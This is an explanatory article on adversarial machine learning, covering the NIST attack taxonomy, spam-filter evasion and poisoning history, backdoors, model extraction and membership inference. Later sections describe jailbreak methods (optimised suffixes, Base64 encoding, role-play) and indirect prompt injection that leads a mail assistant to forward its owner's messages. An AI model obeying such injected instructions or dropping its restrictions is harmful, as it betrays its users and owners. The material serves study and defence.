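# Adversarial machine learning: how attacks are classified, and how conferences such as Black Hat shape which threats get attention

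## What adversarial machine learning studies and how the field began

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit how a system learns from data, and of defences against them. One of the oldest examples is the spam filter. Instead of writing its rules by hand, engineers collect messages that people have marked as spam or legitimate, and a program learns which features separate the two groups. A spammer can exploit this by rewording a message until the filter lets it through, or by slipping misleading messages into the collection from which the filter learns. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) defines the field as the study of attacks that exploit the "statistical, data-based nature" of such systems. It was written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which wanted a common vocabulary for the subject.

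### The basic terms

A spam filter is a classifier, a program that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. During training, it adjusts its internal numbers to fit messages that people have already labelled, and during deployment it labels new ones. A malware detector works the same way on files.

A common early design, naive Bayes, shows how little mystery there is in the learning. For every word in its vocabulary, the training program counts how often the word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. A new message then gets the score

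log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σᵢ log [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legitimate)]

where xᵢ records whether word i is present. A word that is commoner in spam pushes the total up, a word that is commoner in legitimate mail pulls it down, and the filter blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. Nothing in the sum depends on what the message means.

A language model also learns from examples, in very large bodies of text, but unlike a classifier it produces text instead of a label. A language model connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line becomes an agent, which can act as well as answer. Given the same incoming e-mail, a classifier determines whether it reaches the inbox, a language model might summarise it, and an agent might reply to it or forward the attachment. NIST calls classifiers predictive AI, and language models and agents generative AI.

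Whether a spam filter is secure depends on who is attacking it. A threat model describes the attacker in three parts: their goal, their capability (what they can change or reach) and their knowledge. One spammer wants any advertisement to arrive, can write the body of a message, and knows only which test messages got through. Another wants a rival's offer to disappear from a customer's inbox, and can get messages into the training data. The same filter may stop one of them and fail against the other. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) express the three parts as an optimisation problem in which the attacker uses what they know to choose, from the permitted changes, those that best achieve the goal. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, add that a useful threat model must meaningfully restrict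 the attacker while leaving room for damage, because otherwise one side always wins and there is nothing to study.

### Attacks on AI, attacks with AI, and ordinary flaws

Security conferences group quite different topics under AI. Black Hat USA is a yearly Las Vegas conference for practitioners, the people who build, run or defend deployed systems. A review board selects its research talks, called briefings. The newsletter tl;dr sec's *Every AI Talk from BSidesLV and BlackHat USA 2024* collects the abstracts from that year's Black Hat and BSidesLV, another Las Vegas security conference. Three of these abstracts show the range of topics.

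Emanuel Valente presented ways of getting hidden network traffic past the machine-learning models that try to detect it. This attacks an AI system by exploiting what the model has learned, much as spammers do to get past a filter. Arun Vishwanath, Fred Heiding and colleagues described a phishing bot in which a language model automates the whole job, from collecting targets to checking who clicked. Here the AI is a tool that works as its operator intends, and the victim is a person reading e-mail. Hillai Ben-Sasson and Sagi Tzadik, of the security company Wiz, used malicious models to break into services that host AI models, including Hugging Face and Replicate, and reached other customers' private data. The services had failed to keep customers separated from one another, which is an ordinary software flaw in a product that contains AI.

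Vassilev and colleagues limit their taxonomy to attacks on AI systems and leave flaws in the surrounding platform to older cybersecurity taxonomies. The distinction is sound, but an attacker can quickly go from exploiting a platform flaw to attacking a model. Ben-Sasson and Tzadik also gained the ability to overwrite models on those services, so they could have planted a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off) in models that other people download. In a BSidesLV talk on this kind of attack, Suha Sabi Hussain of the security firm Trail of Bits described how she used bugs in the software that reads model files to put backdoors into models. In such cases it seems best to classify each step by the weakness it exploited, rather than the whole incident by the product affected.

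Some work called AI security falls outside adversarial machine learning. Sven Cattell, also at BSidesLV, complained that many "AI red teamers" (testers who stage attacks on a system so that its owner can fix it) spend their time stopping chatbots from saying embarrassing things or checking for bias. He objected that this work involves no adversary.

### Spam, worms and spoiled training data

Spammers were attacking learned filters before researchers had a theory of such attacks. According to *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), naive Bayes filters did well at first, until spammers learned to insert innocent words and break up suspicious ones with stray punctuation. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) says spam came first because spam detectors were among the first security products to use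 machine learning.

Dalvi and colleagues recast the contest as a game. In the simplest version, the spammer loses one point for each word added to a message and gains twenty for each spam that gets through, so adding up to twenty words is worthwhile. The best strategy is to add words in order of how much they lower the filter's score, until the total drops below the threshold. They tried this on a collection of 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. The filter missed 94 of the spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it. It missed 408 when the spammer could only replace words with synonyms.

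They also built a filter that anticipates the attack by checking whether an innocent-looking message could be spam that was worth disguising. When spammers added words, this filter missed 93 spam messages and blocked no legitimate mail. That recovery depends on the strong assumption that each side knows the other's costs and the spammer has a complete copy of the original filter. The game never settled, even over many rounds. Words that spammers adopted stopped counting as signs of legitimate mail, so spammers dropped them, and the words became useful again.

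A year later, Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and dropped it. Their attacker has a test account behind the filter and can see which messages arrive. The attacker starts with a legitimate message that gets through and removes its differences from the intended spam one at a time, restoring any difference whose removal gets the message blocked. The attacker then looks for pairs of remaining differences that a single change could replace. Lowd and Meek proved that, for filters that add up word scores, this method never makes more than twice the minimum number of changes needed to get the spam through.

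Lowd and Meek tested the procedure on two filters they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. With a list of 1,000 common English words, the attacker typically had to change 34 words to beat a naive Bayes filter and 12 to beat a maximum entropy filter. The attacker needed a median of about 25,000 test messages for the first and 10,000 for the second. Those medians exclude the runs (16.3% and 27.6% over all the word lists) in which the search never found a starting point. A spammer who sent 25,000 test messages to one account would very likely be noticed, but Lowd and Meek had designed the procedure to be easy to analyse and expected that knowledge of the domain would cut the number sharply.

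Both papers concern evasion, where the attacker changes the input to a trained filter. The origin of poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training itself, is less clear. Vassilev and colleagues date the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against worm detection, and to 2008, against spam filters, but practitioners were arguing about poisoning earlier. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (February 2006) distinguished tricks that get spam delivered from tricks that make a filter treat innocent words as suspicious and block real mail. The article cites a 2004 technical report in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam in a filter's training set. The filter's precision fell, meaning that a larger share of what it blocked was legitimate.

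*Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, 2006) describes an attack on worm detection. A worm is a program that spreads itself across a network, and a signature generator gathers suspicious traffic and extracts patterns that other machines can use to recognise the worm. The generators of the time could tolerate accidental errors in the gathered traffic. But when Perdisci and colleagues deliberately added harmless traffic that the system would classify as worm traffic, the generator could no longer produce an accurate signature.

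In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a real filter, in the same way. Their paper, *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, reported that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the filter useless. The attacker sends spam that contains a huge list of dictionary words. Once the filter has trained on those messages as spam, it treats ordinary words as suspicious and blocks ordinary mail. A narrower version of the attack stops a victim from receiving one particular message. SpamBayes users heard of the work quickly, through the project's mailing list rather than a conference talk. Justin Mason (2008) forwarded the abstract to the list that April in a post headed *interesting paper*.

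### Neural networks, from two directions

Biggio and Roli recount that by 2010 researchers knew that filters which add up word scores were easy to evade, and many hoped that more complicated classifiers would resist. Šrndić and Laskov seemed to confirm this in 2013 with a detector of malicious PDF files. Their most aggressive evasion strategy worked on only 0.025% of the malicious files when they used a nonlinear classifier, where the effect of a feature depends on the other features present. Biggio's group suspected that the attack was weak and the classifier no stronger than earlier ones. Even in a nonlinear classifier, the gradient (the slope of the score at the current input) gives the direction in which the score falls fastest, so an attacker can lower the score by changing the input in small steps in that direction. The group used this method to evade nonlinear classifiers, including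 neural networks. The attack also worked when they computed the gradient on a substitute model they had trained on similar data. Šrndić and Laskov later used the attack to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all.

Szegedy and colleagues found nearly the same thing in the same year while trying to understand what image-recognition networks respond to. They searched for the smallest change to a picture that would alter its label. They expected to see a different background or shape, but the altered pictures looked identical to the originals. They called such inputs adversarial examples, a term still used today.

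Biggio and Roli have a stake in this account, since Biggio led one of the two teams and the other got most of the fame. But Vassilev and colleagues also treat the discoveries as independent, and the mathematics supports the claim that the teams had different purposes. Szegedy's team looked for the smallest change that would flip the label, which measures how unstable a network is. Biggio's team set a limit on the size of the change and pushed the malicious file's score as low as it would go within that limit, which measures what an attacker with given means can achieve. A defender can raise the limit step by step and see how fast the protection fails.

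For years, papers in the field appeared at separate venues, though the split did not neatly match the division between machine-learning and security researchers. Dalvi's and Lowd's papers came out at KDD, a data-mining conference, while Perdisci's and Nelson's went to security meetings. According to the timeline in *SoK* (2016), a survey of machine learning in security, the first workshop on AI and security (AISec) was held in 2008 as part of a computer-security conference. A paper entitled "Adversarial Machine Learning" appeared at AISec in 2011. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, did not hold its first workshop on learning, security and privacy until 2014. By then the image results were attracting many new researchers, and Biggio and Roli complain that many of them thought the field began in 2014 and rediscovered results that had already been published.

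The newcomers also accepted different evidence that a defence worked. A typical paper proposed a defence and reported how often the defended model still labelled pictures correctly after changes below some fixed size. Gilmer and colleagues, most of them at Google Brain, judged that these papers mostly studied "abstract, toy games" with no link to a specific security concern. They exempted the older work on spam, malware and network intrusion, where the attacker's limits came from a real task. They also accepted that there are good scientific reasons to study small changes to images, as long as nobody presents the results as security. Security researchers also ask whether a defence survives an attacker who knows about it and adapts, and much of the new work did badly on that test. Vassilev and colleagues record that Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples,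 and that Tramèr and colleagues later circumvented thirteen defences.

### Language models and the size of the literature

Language models changed what an attacker has to do. To get past a spam filter, a spammer looks for words that change the message's score. A mail assistant built on a language model receives both its owner's instructions and the messages it reads as ordinary language, so the spammer can write an instruction in a message and hope that the model follows it. This attack is called prompt injection. If the assistant is an agent, the instruction may get it to send a file. Developers also train their models to refuse harmful requests, and attackers now target those safeguards too. Vassilev and colleagues give generative AI a separate taxonomy, which keeps poisoning from the older work and adds attacks through prompts.

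They also counted more than 11,354 references since 2021 on arXiv, the open server where researchers post papers, as of July 2024. Earlier, Biggio and Roli found more than 150 papers in the two years to 2017, and Anderson (2021), in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, counted more than 2,300 in the previous six years. The three counts probably did not include the same things, so they don't give a reliable growth rate, but the field has clearly grown.

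Hyrum Anderson, then at Microsoft, had spoken at Black Hat and later co-wrote the NIST document. He cited his count of 2,300 papers alongside a survey in which almost 90% of companies and government bodies said they were not equipped to protect their machine-learning models. When his team staged attacks on Microsoft's own systems, the safeguards that mattered most were access control and permissions, which did not come from the research in those papers.

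## Classifying attacks by what the attacker wants

Attacks on the same spam filter can do different kinds of damage. Rewording a spam message lets it through, while flooding the filter's training data can make the filter block so much ordinary mail that its owner switches it off. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), by Barreno, Nelson, Sears and two co-authors, proposed a way to sort such attacks. Nelson and Barreno published their attack on SpamBayes two years later, and members of the group extended the scheme in 2010.

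### Influence, violation and specificity

The scheme has three axes. An attack's influence is causative if the attacker can change the training data, and exploratory if they can only send inputs to a trained filter. The security violation is one of integrity if harmful input passes as harmless, and one of availability if the system rejects legitimate input, often so much that people stop using it. An attack is targeted if the attacker cares about particular inputs, and indiscriminate if any will do. eCampusOntario's *Categories of Attacks*, a chapter of an open textbook, still teaches these axes and points out that removing training examples is as much a causative attack as adding them.

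Three of the early attacks on spam filters fit the scheme as follows.

| Attack | Influence | Violation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding innocent words so that any advertisement gets through | Exploratory | Integrity | Indiscriminate |
| Sending spam full of dictionary words so that the filter learns to block ordinary mail | Causative | Availability | Indiscriminate |
| Sending spam that contains the likely words of one expected message, so that the filter blocks that message | Causative | Availability | Targeted |

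Spammers have also poisoned a filter to get spam through. Vassilev and colleagues report several large efforts against Gmail's filter, in which attackers sent millions of e-mails to mislead it so that their later malicious messages would pass. These were causative attacks on integrity, so a defender who knows only that an attack is poisoning can't tell what damage to expect.

### The NIST report and its four goals

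Integrity and availability, as the table uses them, both concern a classifier's mistakes. An attacker may instead want to find out whose messages trained a filter, or to copy the filter, and neither requires the filter to make a mistake. NIST's taxonomy puts these cases under a third goal, privacy, and adds a fourth, misuse, for generative AI.

The taxonomy goes back to a draft that NIST (2019) released for comment. NIST replaced it in March 2023 with the first public draft of Vassilev and colleagues, then by only two authors, Apostol Vassilev of NIST and Alina Oprea of Northeastern University. Alie Fordyce and Hyrum Anderson, of the security company Robust Intelligence, joined for the edition published in January 2024, which is numbered 2023. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute and Maia Hamin of the US AI Safety Institute joined for the March 2025 edition, by which time Robust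 Intelligence belonged to Cisco. The current text therefore has contributors from government bodies in two countries, a university and a company that sells security products.

NIST's guidance is voluntary. In March 2025, NIST said it planned to update the report every year, but there seems to be no newer edition or draft. NIST's web page for the 2025 edition by Vassilev and colleagues mentions a corrected file and an index error that a future revision will fix, but no successor. The OECD's online list of AI policies still lists the 2025 edition in an entry updated in May 2026.

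In an availability breakdown, the attacker stops others from getting timely, reliable service. In an integrity violation, the attacker makes the system work against its purpose and produce the output the attacker wants. A privacy compromise leaks restricted or proprietary information about the training data or the model. Misuse means getting around the technical restrictions that the owner of a generative system has placed on its use. Stage of learning, access and knowledge are separate dimensions of the taxonomy.

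Most of the changes between the last two editions concern generative AI. NIST highlights two changes, a restructured section on generative AI and a new index of attacks. The index numbers each attacker goal, from NISTAML.01 for availability to NISTAML.04 for misuse, and gives each class of attack a longer number, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion and NISTAML.033 for membership inference. The new edition also has sections on agents and on attacks outside the laboratory.

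The January 2024 edition of Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy included model files that run an attacker's code when somebody loads them. The 2025 edition drops that section, which leaves those files to ordinary software security. Of the supply-chain attacks, it keeps only those that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning.

The fourth goal also changed. In the older edition it was "abuse", which covered any attack that repurposed a system for the attacker's own ends. Examples included writing phishing e-mails and getting Microsoft's Bing Chat to deny that Albert Einstein won a Nobel Prize. Under the narrower 2025 definition, making a chatbot misinform its user is an integrity violation, so the same kind of attack changed category in fourteen months. In their Cisco post about the new edition, Anderson and Fordyce themselves still describe misuse in roughly the old way, as repurposing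 a model's capabilities for malicious ends.

### Evasion

Write θ for the numbers the model has learned, x for the input that the attacker wants to change and y for its correct label. The loss L measures how wrong the model is about an input, and training works by making it small. The attacker tries to make it large:

maximise over δ:  L(θ, x + δ, y)  subject to  ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here δ is the change to the input, ‖δ‖ is its size, and ε is the largest change that the attacker can afford.

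Projected gradient descent, one of the standard methods that Vassilev and colleagues describe, solves this with small steps along the gradient, much as Biggio's group did. Whenever the total change exceeds ε, the attacker moves back to the nearest permitted input before taking the next step. The fast gradient sign method, which is older, takes a single step and so needs less computation.

Changes too small to notice can be enough to alter a classifier's decision because they act on many features at once. Take a filter that adds up 1,000 features, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. Moving every feature by 0.05 in whichever direction helps the attacker shifts the total by 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 5, which may well move the message across the threshold. For small changes, neural networks often behave as if they also added up weighted inputs, and a photograph has far more than 1,000 pixels.

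An attacker who wants a particular wrong label t instead looks for the change δ that makes L(θ, x + δ, t) small. Researchers have shown that a person wearing specially printed spectacle frames can escape a face recogniser or pass for somebody else, but only the impersonation needs a chosen label. Vassilev and colleagues call evasion with a chosen label "targeted", whereas in the older scheme from Barreno's group the word refers to the inputs that the attacker cares about.

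For spam and malware, a limit on the size of the change is usually the wrong constraint. A spammer can add whole paragraphs as long as the advertisement still makes sense, whereas a malware author may break a program by changing one byte. Vassilev and colleagues cite two studies, on network traffic and on phishing and malicious domains, which found that methods from image recognition produce inputs that could not occur in practice. A realistic constraint would replace ‖δ‖ ≤ ε with a condition such as "the file still runs and does the same thing", but searching for attacks under that condition is much harder.

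### Poisoning and backdoors

A poisoner has a harder calculation to make, because the model does not exist yet. The attacker has to choose training examples while anticipating what the defender's training program will make of them. This gives an optimisation inside an optimisation:

maximise over P:  L(θ*, V)  where  θ* = the θ that minimises L(θ, D ∪ P)

P is the set of poisoned examples, D is the rest of the training data, and V is the set of inputs that the attacker wants the model to get wrong. The right-hand part is the defender's ordinary training. To solve the problem directly, the attacker would pick some poisoned examples, train a model on P and D together, measure its errors on V, adjust the examples to raise those errors, and train again. Since every round requires a training run, attackers use approximations or work on a substitute model. The crudest method is label flipping,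 where the attacker gives training examples the wrong labels, but doing general damage this way may require flipping a large share of the data.

The contents of V determine the goal. If V holds all ordinary mail, the formula describes an availability attack, such as the one that made SpamBayes useless. If V holds a few chosen messages, Vassilev and colleagues call the attack targeted poisoning and count it as an integrity violation. The two schemes therefore classify the last attack in the table above differently. Barreno's group looks at whether legitimate mail gets through, so they count blocking one expected e-mail as a targeted attack on availability, but it seems to be an integrity violation under NIST's definitions.

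Many attackers who poison training data cannot choose the labels. Someone who uploads files to a malware-sharing service, for example, has to leave the labelling to antivirus programs. Vassilev and colleagues call poisoning under this limit "clean-label". The dictionary attack on SpamBayes also works under this limit, because the victim correctly labels the poisoned messages as spam.

A backdoor adds a trigger. In the first such attack, which Gu and colleagues published in 2017, the attacker puts a small patch on some of the training images and changes their labels to a class of the attacker's choice. The model learns that the patch means that class. After training, it satisfies two conditions:

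f(x) = y for ordinary inputs, and f(x with the trigger) = t

where f(x) is the label the model gives and t is the attacker's class. The same trick against a spam filter would be to get messages with an odd phrase into the training data as legitimate mail, and later to put the phrase into spam. Because the model behaves normally without the trigger, a test on ordinary messages won't reveal the problem. The attacker does need to reach the system twice, once to plant the association and once to use it. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control over both training data and later inputs, although an attacker can also plant one through the training code.

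### Membership inference and model extraction

Membership inference is a way of finding out whether a given record was in a model's training data. That can matter a great deal if, say, all the records came from patients with one rare disease. It is a hypothesis test between two possibilities:

H₀: the record was not in the training data
H₁: the record was in the training data

Training lowers the loss on the examples used, and the simplest test relies on this. The attacker submits the record, computes the loss from the model's output, and decides for H₁, that the record was in the training set, if L(θ, x, y) < τ. The threshold τ is often set to the average loss on training examples.

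The weakness of a single threshold is that some records are easy. A filter will recognise a blatant advertisement for pills whether or not it trained on that very message. Carlini and colleagues therefore compare the model's answer with what one would expect for this particular record. The attacker trains a number of imitation models, called shadow models, some on data that includes the record and some on data that does not. The attacker then notes the score s that each gives to the record, fits a bell curve to each of the two groups, and computes

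Λ = p(s | record in the training data) / p(s | record not in the training data)

for the score from the real model. Suppose the scores centre on 6 for shadow models that saw the record and on 3 for those that did not, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the real model gives 5.5, then Λ = e³, or about 20. The score is 20 times more probable if the record was in the training data. Where the attacker sets the cut-off for Λ depends on how many false accusations they can accept.

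Model extraction aims at the model rather than the data, and for simple models it takes only school algebra. Suppose a spam filter returns the probability p that a message is spam, and computes it by logistic regression, which means that

log [p / (1 − p)] = b + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ

where xᵢ is 1 if word i is present and 0 otherwise. An empty message reveals b. A message that contains only word i reveals b + wᵢ, and subtraction gives wᵢ. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, the attacker needs 1,001 messages to copy the filter exactly, provided that it returns precise probabilities. Tramèr and colleagues first demonstrated model stealing against several online machine-learning services, whose models included logistic regression, decision trees and neural networks.

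Attackers can extract less from larger models. Vassilev and colleagues cite results that exact extraction is impossible in general, and that even building a model that always gives the same answers is computationally intractable in the worst case. But partial information or a rough copy may be enough for an attacker. Carlini and colleagues recovered the width of the internal representation and one layer of commercial language models by querying them. An attacker can also use a rough copy as a substitute for the target when preparing an evasion attack. Vassilev and colleagues therefore say that model extraction is often a step towards another attack rather than an end in itself, which makes it awkward to classify by the attacker's goal.

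### Energy-latency attacks and jailbreaks

Availability attacks don't have to touch the training data. In an energy-latency attack, the attacker looks for inputs that take as much work as possible to process:

maximise over x:  cost(θ, x)

where the cost is the time or energy that the model spends on x. The attacker needs only the ability to send inputs. Against older networks this took an optimisation procedure, and researchers call the resulting inputs sponge examples. As the January 2024 edition of Vassilev and colleagues points out, an attacker can slow down a language model simply by instructing it to do a long task in the background.

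The typical misuse attack is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a language model to answer a request that its developer trained it to refuse. One kind is mathematically very close to evasion. The attacker appends a string s to a forbidden request r and searches for the string that makes a compliant opening most likely:

maximise over s:  log P("Sure" | r + s)

A language model writes one piece of text at a time, each depending on what came before, so a model that has begun with "Sure" will often go on to comply. Text cannot change by tiny amounts as pixels can, so the attacker swaps pieces of the string s, using the gradient or trial and error to choose the swaps. Some strings found using one model also work on others.

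Other jailbreaks need no mathematics. A user can write the request in Base64, an encoding that a capable model can read but its safety training may barely have covered, or ask the model to play a character who never refuses. A poisoner can reach the same goal with a backdoor, by training the model to drop its restrictions whenever a certain word appears.

### Where the goals overlap

Indirect prompt injection fits NIST's scheme least well. Prompt injection is indirect when the instructions arrive in content that the model reads for somebody else, such as an e-mail to a mail assistant's owner. An instruction to do a long calculation before anything else attacks availability, one to misreport the sender's terms attacks integrity, and one to forward the owner's last ten messages attacks privacy. Only that sentence of the e-mail changes, while the attacker's technique and access stay the same.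 Vassilev and colleagues discuss the attack under these three goals and write that it can serve "at least" three. Their diagram seems to list it under a fourth, misuse, as well, and in the older edition they discussed it under all four.

The identifiers make this harder to follow. Indirect prompt injection has a single number, NISTAML.015, which looks like an availability number but also appears under integrity and privacy. Model poisoning has three numbers, one each for availability, integrity and the supply chain. Counting incidents by identifier would therefore combine different kinds of damage from indirect prompt injection, and could split model poisoning into three separate counts.

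A supply-chain attack is a method rather than a goal. An attacker who publishes a poisoned model for others to download may want to break their systems, plant a backdoor or steal their data. Yet the index gives the supply chain its own top-level number, NISTAML.05, next to the four goals. Anderson and Fordyce explain in their Cisco post that the diagram leaves out supply-chain attacks because they are "not a violation specific to a model", an argument that applies equally to the index.

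Vassilev and colleagues use "privacy" to cover both patients' medical records and companies' trade secrets, including the instructions a developer writes for a chatbot, which the developer may want to keep secret and an outsider may try to extract. They acknowledge that other security taxonomies would say "confidentiality", but keep "privacy" because the field tends to use it. The choice has practical consequences because the same defence does not protect both kinds of information. Differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one record can affect the result, protects people in the training data against membership inference but gives no guarantee against model extraction. A company could therefore truthfully advertise strong privacy protection for a model that a competitor can copy.

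Misuse differs from the other goals because the attacker is the user. In a jailbreak, the model does what the user asks and any victim is somebody outside the conversation, whereas the user is usually the victim when a stranger's e-mail hijacks an assistant. Whether a request counts as an attack depends on the rules set by the model's owner. A request for working exploit code may violate a public chatbot's restrictions but be ordinary work on a security company's own model. Vassilev and colleagues therefore classify the methods of getting round restrictions and leave open which uses an owner ought to restrict. That is reasonable for a technical vocabulary, but a count of misuse attacks then partly depends on how strict the owners are.

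### Why the goals are still worth keeping

Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge these overlaps, explaining that some attacks appear several times because one technique can serve different goals. The overlaps would be a serious fault if each attack had to have exactly one place. But if the goals are treated as labels, and an attack can have several, they give defenders most of what they need.

Classifying attacks by goal helps a defender decide what to look for. Availability poisoning usually lowers the accuracy figures that the operator already monitors, because it makes the model worse at everything. Targeted poisoning may change the answers for only a handful of inputs and barely affect those figures, and a backdoor has no visible effect until someone uses the trigger. Classifying by technique alone would put all three under poisoning and hide these differences.

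Categories based on the attacker's goals have also lasted better than those based on techniques. The 2006 scheme already included integrity and availability, which now cover attacks on language models as well, while NIST had to restructure its list of attacks on generative AI after little more than a year. Security staff who have never trained a model also know these terms. Anderson, who is defending his own work, says in the Cisco post that taxonomies help "in improving communication and collaboration" in a fast-moving field. A shared term for the damage is probably the easiest place for security and machine learning staff to start.

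Most of the remaining trouble comes from using the attacker's goal to describe the route and the victim too. An incident report can list the three separately. For the hijacked mail assistant, it would record a privacy compromise against the assistant's owner, carried out by indirect prompt injection through an incoming e-mail. For a copied spam filter, it would also record a privacy compromise, but against the company that built the filter and carried out by model extraction through ordinary queries.

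## Classifying attacks by what the attacker can reach and know

NIST's taxonomy classifies attacks by the attacker's capability and knowledge as well as by goal, because these affect which defences work. Suppose two people want to get the same malicious file past the same detector. One works for the company that trains the detector and can read and alter the model. The other has only the file and an e-mail address to send it to. A defence that stops the outsider may do nothing against the employee.

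An invented detector helps to keep the two apart. It describes every file by four numbers, called features, and flags the file if the score w·x + b is above 0. In training it has learned the values

w = (2, −1, 0.5, 1.5) and b = −1

The attacker's file has the features x = (1, 0.2, 1, 0.4), so its score is

2 × 1 − 1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 + 1.5 × 0.4 − 1 = 1.9

and the detector flags it.

### What the attacker can change

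Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities for attacks on predictive AI. The most obvious is control of testing data, the inputs to the finished model. Here the attacker can edit the file to change each of its features by up to some amount e in either direction.

An attacker who controls the model can change its parameters instead of editing the file. Lowering b from −1 to −3 reduces the score to −0.1, so the file passes. An outsider can sometimes gain partial control through federated learning, in which many participants train a model together by sending updates to a central server, because any participant can send a malicious update. An attacker who controls source code can alter the program that trains the model, or something the program relies on, such as a library or random number generator.

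Control of training data lets the attacker add or alter some of the files the detector learns from. The label limit in clean-label poisoning restricts this capability. The last capability, query access, lets the attacker submit files and see the answers. The attacker can learn a great deal this way without changing the detector.

The main attacks need the following capabilities.

| Attack | What the attacker must be able to do |
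|---|---|
| Evasion | Change the input |
| Evasion guided by the model's answers | Change the input and query the model |
| Availability or targeted poisoning | Change some training data |
| Clean-label poisoning | Change some training data, but not the labels |
| Backdoor | Change some training data and later the input, or change the training code |
| Model poisoning | Change the model |
| Energy-latency attack | Query the model |
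| Membership inference, model extraction | Query the model |

A backdoor works only if the attacker can alter both the training data and the file being classified. Suppose the detector also has a fifth feature, which is 1 if a file contains a certain odd string and 0 otherwise. Almost no file contains the string, so the feature's weight is about zero. The attacker then gets many files with the string into the training data, labeled harmless, and training gives the feature a weight of −2. Files without the string score roughly as before, including the attacker's own, which still scores 1.9. Adding the string to that file lowers its score to −0.1.

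An attacker who can't control the labels may still be able to carry out this attack, because an honest labeller will mark the files with the string as harmless if they really are harmless. But such clean-label backdoors typically take more poisoned examples, according to Vassilev and colleagues.

### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the design of the model. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it, though they may be able to query it. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's design but not its learned parameters, or access to data of the same kind as the training data. For security products, it matters especially whether the attacker knows the features, which are numbers that another program computes from a file, because these are the detector's only input.

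Knowledge of a model is separate from control over it. An employee who can read w and b but not edit them has full knowledge of the model and no control over it. Reading them still helps the employee work out how best to edit the file.

These labels describe what researchers assumed, which may be more than the attack needs. Vassilev and colleagues class the poisoning of SpamBayes as white-box because the attackers knew the training algorithm, the features and the data. But filling spam with dictionary words seems to require little more than a dictionary and knowing that the filter counts words.

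### One file and four attackers

A white-box attacker sees that the first, third and fourth weights are positive and the second is negative. The best edit lowers three features by e and raises the second by e, which reduces the score by

e × (2 + 1 + 0.5 + 1.5) = 5e

Any e above 0.38 is enough to evade the detector, because 5 × 0.38 = 1.9. If e is only 0.3, the score only falls to 0.4, and the detector still flags the file even though the attacker has complete knowledge.

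The next attacker doesn't know the weights but can query the detector and see its scores. The attacker can recover the weights by the same subtraction used to copy the spam filter. A file with the features (0, 0, 0, 0) scores −1, which is b, and one with the features (1, 0, 0, 0) scores 1, so the first weight is 2. Three more queries give the other weights. After these five queries, the attacker knows as much about the model as the white-box attacker does, and again needs an e just above 0.38.

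Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that this count is general. To copy a linear model with d features, d + 1 queries are necessary and sufficient. On several public data sets, they copied such models with 41 queries on average and never needed more than 113. They also distinguished direct queries, in which the attacker submits the features, from indirect ones, in which the attacker submits a file and the system computes them. The five queries above are direct. With indirect queries, the attacker must build a working file for each set of features, perhaps without knowing what the features measure.

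A company might respond by hiding the scores and returning only "flagged" or "not flagged". The attacker then takes one flagged file and one unflagged file and tests the point halfway between them. The result shows which half the boundary crosses, so the attacker keeps that half and tests its midpoint. Ten queries narrow the interval to about a thousandth of its original length. With four features, four boundary points fix the whole boundary, provided that no ordinary plane contains all four, so the attacker needs about 40 queries. The labels can't distinguish w and b from 2w and 2b, but the attacker doesn't need to, because both pairs produce the same decisions.

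With the scores hidden, the attack still works but needs eight times as many queries. For more complicated models, the label-only attacks of Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries as attacks that used scores.

Evasion can take even fewer queries, because the best edit depends only on the signs of the weights, not on the whole boundary. After finding one boundary point in ten queries, the attacker can start from its unflagged side and raise each feature slightly in turn. If the detector then flags the file, that feature's weight is positive. With four features, this takes about 14 queries instead of 40, and with 1,000 features, about 1,010 instead of 10,000.

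Nelson and colleagues proved a much more general version of this point in *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010). Lowd and Meek's procedure for spam filters had located the boundary. Nelson's group showed that an attacker can find a nearly minimal change without reconstructing the boundary, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features. The result covers any classifier for which either the flagged or the unflagged inputs form a convex set, meaning that a straight line between two members never leaves the set. Their longer paper, *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), adds that one of the methods beats Lowd and Meek's even for linear filters. Both papers assume that the classifier stays the same during the search. A company breaks that assumption if it often retrains its detector or closes accounts that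 submit long runs of nearly identical files.

The fourth attacker can't query the detector at all. They collect similar files, train a substitute and attack that instead. Suppose the substitute gets three signs right but gives the second feature a positive weight. The attacker lowers all four features. Three of these changes help, but the other raises the true score by e, so the total falls by only

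e × (2 − 1 + 0.5 + 1.5) = 3e

Now e must exceed 0.63. If e is 0.4, the white-box attacker gets the file through, but this attacker still has a score of 0.7 and might not find out until the attack fails.

| What the attacker has | Queries | Change needed per feature |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | 0 | Just over 0.38 |
| Scores | 5 | Just over 0.38 |
| Labels only | About 40, or 14 for the signs alone | Just over 0.38 |
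| A substitute with one wrong sign | 0 | Just over 0.63 |

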